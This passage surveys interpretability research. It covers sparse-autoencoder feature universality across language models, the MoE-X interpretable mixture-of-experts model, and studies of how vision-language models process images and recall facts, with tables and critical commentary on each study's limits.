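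These scores cover only the feature pairs that passed the filtering, typically about 20%. In a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, only 7% passed, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The filter uses the features' activity, while the scores use their directions, so passing the filter does not guarantee a high score. Some sets of pairs with an average activity correlation of about 0.6 scored only 0.03 on SVCCA. But the filter favours features that respond to the same recognisable words, so the results are little evidence about the pairs it removed.

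The discarded features may still be meaningful. One feature may respond to the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because it follows a name, and another to the mark in "that cat ate!" because the words before it relate to food. The method can pair these features even though they represent different things. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing features that responded to full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

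The second limit is that the researchers correlate activity token by token, so the models must divide text into the same tokens. They therefore compared closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or successive versions of Gemma. Such models may be similar because they share training data and design, so the scores are weak evidence that language models in general converge.

Lan and colleagues checked whether the text alone could produce the similarity. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with mostly random weights and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs remained after filtering. This suggests that the similarity depends on what the models learned, though the SAEs in this test were trained much less than those in the main comparisons.

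The researchers also compared groups of features that respond to related words in layers 3 and 5 of the two Pythia models and layers 12 and 14 of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The figures in brackets are averages after shuffling the partners within a group.

| Group | Pythia: features | Pythia: SVCCA (shuffled) | Gemma: features | Gemma: SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
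| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

"Emotions" has the highest score, 0.83 in the Pythia pair, but it is also the smallest group there, and small groups are more likely to score high by chance. The score for "Countries" in the Gemma pair was not statistically significant, because about 7% of shuffled pairings scored at least as high, above the 5% threshold.

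The names of the groups also overstate what the method shows. A feature counted as emotional if one of its five strongest tokens was on a word list drafted by GPT-4 and edited by the researchers. In the smaller Pythia model, the most common words among the "Emotions" features were "free" and "pain", with four features each, but a feature for "free" could just as well be about prices.

### Are the features shared or idiosyncratic?

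Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features even if only their random starting values differ. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued the same year that SAE features are not basic units of a model, because they change with the number of features the SAE may learn. A difference found between two models' features may therefore come from the SAEs, and a feature's label may describe only how one SAE divides up the activations.

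Lan and colleagues cite both papers in their later version and accept that many features are idiosyncratic. They reply that they claim only "weak" universality, in which some subspaces (regions spanned by groups of features) have a similar structure. They say SAEs can reveal these subspaces, but not consistently. Their own tests support this, since two SAEs for Pythia-70m with different starting values averaged only 0.376 on SVCCA when the researchers compared the same layers, far below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. They attributed the low score to short training, because these SAEs had seen 100 million tokens and the public ones for the same model about 8 billion. A low score can therefore result from a poor SAE as well as from a real difference between models.

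In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offered an explanation for the disagreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features had a close match in nearly every other SAE, while about 10% had a match in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to rare word fragments or punctuation, and removing them hardly worsened the rebuilt activations. Longer training reduced their share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

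The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Any two directions that are not parallel can describe every point on a plane, so two SAEs can learn different directions for the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. SAEs recovered ordinary features almost every time, but features that shared a two-dimensional subspace reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

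The result also supports the doubts raised in the essay about automatic labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic explanations of them could score well.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) say in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that this work reconciles Paulo and Belrose with Lan's group. It does so only for SAEs of a single model, since the GPT-2 experiment did not test whether different models share subspaces. Ghosh and colleagues also compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that two SAEs have learned the same features.

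In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared less closely related models. They chose Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and Mambas, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Most of the SAE features they isolated were similar in the two. This supports universality better than a comparison of two Gemma models does, because a shared architecture cannot explain the similarity.

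Researchers have also tried to build the correspondence into the SAE. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on several vision models so that it could take activations from any of them and approximate those of the others. *SharedSAE* (2026) aims for a single set of features for language models. With a shared set, each label can apply to every model used in training, which would address part of the complaint Davies and Khakzar made in 2024.

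## An interpretable language model and two studies of images inside language models

An SAE interprets an already trained model. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead tried to build a language model, MoE-X, whose own neurons would be easier to interpret. The first author is Xingyi Yang, of Oxford and the National University of Singapore. Khakzar is third of seven authors, and the paper does not list their individual contributions. It appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the page *Ashkan Khakzar* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography.

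### Many experts as one wide, sparse layer

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Yang and colleagues expected these neurons to be less polysemantic if there were more of them, so that concepts would not have to share neurons, and if only a few were active at once. But a very wide MLP takes a lot of computation, because the model has to compute every neuron for every token.

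A mixture of experts reduces the cost. It replaces the single MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Expert *j* computes a list of activations *z*⁽ʲ⁾ and turns it into an output with a matrix *W*⁽ʲ⁾. The router gives the expert a weight ωⱼ, which is zero if the expert is not chosen. The output of the layer is

*y* = Σⱼ ωⱼ(*W*⁽ʲ⁾*z*⁽ʲ⁾) = Σⱼ *W*⁽ʲ⁾(ωⱼ*z*⁽ʲ⁾) = *Wz*

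The second step works because ωⱼ is a single number. In the last expression, *W* is all the experts' matrices side by side and *z* is all their weighted activations end to end. This is the formula for an ordinary but much wider MLP. In the chess models described below, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. The router picks two experts per token, so at least 12,288 entries of *z* are zero.

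The 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts can still be polysemantic, and in a standard design nearly all of them are active. GELU, a common activation function, turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers. Yang and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero.

They also changed the router. A standard router learns to pick the experts that most improve the model's predictions, whereas the one in MoE-X picks those likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would mean running all eight experts, so the router estimates the number. It treats an expert's weights as random draws from bell curves. Each neuron's input then also follows a bell curve, with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ that depend on the token. If the expert has *D* neurons, the expected number above zero is

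*D* · Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 gives about 47, so the router would prefer the second expert. The estimates closely tracked the real counts. On average about 4,091 neurons were active with GELU, 313 with ReLU and a standard router, and 166 with both changes.

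### Results on chess and ordinary text

Interpretability is hard to score because nobody has a full list of the concepts a language model should represent. Chess provides such a list. Yang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character in 16 million online games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never saw a board, but the moves determine where every piece stands. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 statements of the form "a white knight is on f3", and the researchers knew which were true at each point.

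They used two scores, for which a perfect result is 1. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron for each statement predicts it, averaged over all statements. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be reproduced using only the neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a statement.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model in the style of GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
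| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X is barely ahead of Switch on coverage. Its advantage is in reconstruction, and nearly all of that comes from ReLU, a much simpler change than the router. SoLU, an activation function other researchers had designed for interpretability, scored below the dense model on both measures (0.306 and 0.343).

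The 0.840 also depends on MoE-X having started from the weights of a trained dense model. When the researchers trained it from scratch, reconstruction was only 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 that a dense model reached with continued training. They explain that each expert learns more slowly because it processes only some of the tokens. They mention starting from dense weights only for MoE-X, so this may account for part of its lead over Switch.

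In an earlier experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per MLP scored 0.53 on coverage, higher than MoE-X. A smaller dense model with an SAE, with about the same total number of parameters, scored 0.45. This supports the idea that width helps. The advantage of experts is that they provide width with less computation, since the dense model had to compute twice as many neurons per token as MoE-X.

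On ordinary text, the researchers measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small with SAE | Switch small | MoE-X small | GPT-2 medium | Switch medium | MoE-X medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 22.83 | 31.60 | 18.36 | 19.42 | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
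| LAMBADA | 32.71 | 38.21 | 27.63 | 28.11 | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText103 | 49.89 | 55.33 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText2 | 44.36 | 49.16 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

Switch did better than MoE-X in five of the eight comparisons, though mostly by a small margin. Both beat GPT-2 in every comparison, but they used more parameters per token (180 million against 124 million for the small models). GPT-2 did considerably worse when its activations were replaced with an SAE's reconstruction of them, because the reconstruction loses information. MoE-X avoids this loss because researchers interpret the model's own neurons.

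To measure interpretability on text, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B describe each of 1,000 neurons and then predict from the description which passages would activate that neuron. The small MoE-X matched GPT-2 with an SAE, and the medium MoE-X scored higher.

Because small models are practical to retrain after changing one part of the design, the researchers could separate the effect of ReLU from that of the router. Small models are less useful for predicting what would happen in a large one. The piece on a given square is a concrete fact that can be specified in advance, and most of the example neurons from the language model responded to surface patterns such as currency symbols, ellipses and hyphenated words. It remains unknown whether single neurons in a far larger model would represent abstract concepts, and how much performance the model would lose as a result.

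### Images in a frozen language model

The two other studies from 2025 are about VLMs. Many VLMs connect an image encoder to a language model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. Developers then usually train the language model further on images. This changes its internal features, so an SAE made for the original model may no longer match them.

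Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the problem by freezing the image encoder CLIP and the language model Gemma-2-2b-it and training only a linear adapter between them. The adapter had to translate images into representations that Gemma could already use. They could therefore measure how closely the activations for an image resemble those for text by testing how well the Gemma Scope SAEs, which other researchers had trained on text, fit them. The SAEs were made for the base version of Gemma rather than the instruction-tuned one, but SAEs usually transfer between such versions.

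The researchers calculated three measures at each layer:

- The reconstruction error is the average of ‖*v* − SAE(*v*)‖² over all image positions, where *v* is the activation at a position and SAE(*v*) is the SAE's copy of it.
- The sparsity measure is the average share of the SAE's features that are active. If it is close to the share for text, the SAE needs about as many features for an image as for words.
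- The description match is the share of images for which GPT-4o judged that at least one of the three strongest features had a description that strongly matched something in the picture. The researchers first removed features that were active too often to be informative.

The error and the share of active features fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the description match rose steeply. All three converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that images map onto the model's language features around that layer but are misaligned in earlier ones. They questioned whether adapters that feed images into the first layer are the best design. The result comes from a single pair of models, although the combination worked reasonably well as a VLM. Its accuracy was 73% on a test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture, compared with 69% for an early LLaVA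 model and 87% for a later one.

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found meaning in much earlier layers. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the activations for the words at eight different layers. They then searched all the stored activations for the five most similar to the activation for one patch of an image. For a patch showing a church tower, a match might be the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image.

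Across 15 VLMs and all the layers examined, 68% of image patches had a fitting word. The figure was 24% with the logit lens, an older method that converts an activation directly into predictions of the next word. In most of the nine VLMs that the researchers built with frozen language models, 60% to 85% of patches had a fitting word at every layer, including the input. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a word also counted as fitting if its connection to the image was abstract or if it described another part of the picture.

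Krojer and colleagues also found that image activations at the input were most similar to text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This may explain the different result of the 2025 study, in which Venhoff and colleagues compared image activations at each layer with the text features of the same layer. If an image activation at layer 2 resembles text at layer 8, the SAE for layer 2 will reconstruct it badly even though it already has a meaning in language. The 2025 study would then show that images match the early layers' own text features poorly, but not that early image representations lack meaning in language. This explanation is unconfirmed for Gemma 2, the model Khakzar's group used, because Krojer and colleagues did not test it.

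Other evidence suggests that language models also refine the image information they receive. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used image activations from inside three VLMs to outline objects. The outlines became more accurate over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and then much less accurate.

### Recognising the glacier too late

*Too Late to Recall* connects the timing of image processing to a practical failure. When someone asks a language model which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, MLPs in the early layers retrieve facts about the glacier at the positions of its name, including that it is in Argentina. Later layers use these facts at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

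Given a photograph instead of the name, a VLM has to recognise the glacier and then recall where it is. Venhoff and colleagues argue that many VLMs finish recognising the subject of an image only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs have already run. The computation does not go back to those MLPs, so the VLM may identify the glacier correctly when asked for its name but still put it in the wrong country.

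To test for the problem, they built a set of 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia. They discarded a question if the VLM couldn't name what was in the picture. They then compared the VLM's answers with those of its original language model, which received the name in text. Eleven of 14 VLMs recalled facts less well from the picture. LLaVA-MORE had the largest relative loss, from 41% to 23%. Models trained on images and text together from the start lost little or nothing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was trained very extensively on images, slightly outperformed its language model.

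### Finding the layers that matter

To find out where the recall happened, the researchers needed to know which internal components affected the answer. Activation patching can test this, but it takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward runs and one backward run:

1. Run the model normally, then again with random noise added to the name or the image.
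2. Measure how far apart the two predictions are. Call this distance *L*.
3. For each component, compute the gradient of *L* with respect to its activations in the corrupted run.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the normal and corrupted activations, add up the products and ignore the sign.

The score for a component at one token is

|Σ (∂*L*/∂*h*_corrupted) × (*h*_normal − *h*_corrupted)|

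where the sum covers all the numbers in its activation *h*. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, which are (3, 1) in the normal run and (1, 2) in the corrupted one. The difference is (2, −1). If the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), the sum is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so restoring the normal activations should reduce *L* by about 1.2. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change.

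The calculation is closely related to Khakzar's Munich work. The quick score used there to choose a critical path is also a gradient times a difference, with zero in place of the corrupted activation. Both methods apply attribution to internal components instead of pixels.

In the language models, scores were high in early layers at the positions of the name and in middle-to-late layers at the last position. The three LLaVA-style VLMs examined used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little accuracy, used both locations even when they received a picture.

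The researchers also trained probes to identify the object in a picture from the activations at each layer. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. This fits the theory, but the probes used activations at the positions of the question, not of the image, so poor early results could mean that the information had not yet moved from the image to the question. Late recognition is also compatible with the findings of Krojer and colleagues, because a patch can resemble the word "ice" long before the model identifies the glacier.

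### Repairing the recall

Venhoff and colleagues' most direct test was to supply the missing step. For each of the three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that the VLM had answered wrongly and its language model had answered correctly. They recorded the early MLP outputs while the language model processed the name, then copied them into the VLM while it processed the picture. On average this recovered 35% of the gap in accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to a random position. Back-patching, which copies the VLM's own later activations into earlier layers and runs the model again, recovered 13%.

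This supports the theory that the LLaVA models lack the output of those early MLPs, but the 35% is probably a generous estimate. The VLM has no position that corresponds to the name, so the researchers chose the one where their gradient score predicted the largest shift towards the language model's answer, which was correct in every question they used. They also reported the result for the range of layers that worked best. Even with these choices, about two-thirds of the gap remained.

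A simpler remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt asks the VLM to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering. Once the VLM has written the name, it can process the name as text from the first layer onwards. The benefit varied widely, as the accuracies for some of the models show:

| VLM | Language model | VLM | Language model, chain of thought | VLM, chain of thought |
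|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The gap nearly or entirely disappeared for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o. For LLaVA-MORE it stayed at 18 points because the language model improved just as much. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to less structured answers. These models are now old, so the scores don't show how well current VLMs perform.

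Venhoff conceived and led the project, designed the methods and ran all the experiments. Khakzar and Sonia Joseph gave detailed feedback throughout and contributed to the manuscript, while Torr and Nanda advised.

### How training on images changes a language model's features

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA-MORE to study how a language model's features change when developers train it on images. This could not be studied in the Gemma model, which was frozen. Khakzar is the third of the paper's seven authors. The researchers took existing SAEs for the original language model, Llama 3.1, and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE's activations. Each feature kept its place in the SAE's list of features, so they could compare its direction before and after this further training.

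About 5% of the features were active during questions about images and were also among the quarter whose direction had changed most. The researchers selected those that were active more often for questions about spatial relations, such as "left of" or "behind". They then kept only the features that stayed active when they replaced the original question with a general request to describe where objects were.

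To test whether the model used a feature, they removed its direction *v* from the activations *y* at the text positions:

*y* ← *y* − (*y* · *v*)*v*

Here *v* has length 1, so the subtraction removes the part of *y* that points along *v*. Removing one feature in layer 7 lowered accuracy on questions about "above" by 15.5 points, but on general yes-or-no questions by only 0.1. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by 0.9 points. These are the most favourable cases, because the researchers listed the features with the largest effects and tested each on the questions that activated it most. Attribution patching traced the spatial features to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers.

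The study also supports part of the earlier result from the frozen model. SAEs trained on image positions left 3.7% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.5% for those trained on text positions. The features of the image-position SAEs also had to change most in the early layers. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used the text-position SAEs for their main analysis. The spatial features they found describe how LLaVA-MORE processes a question about a picture, rather than what it represents at each image patch.

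dblp lists two more papers from 2026 with Khakzar as a co-author. *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models*, with Yang Zhang as first author, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, a preprint from August, is by the same seven researchers as the LLaVA-MORE study, this time with Hunar Batra as first author.
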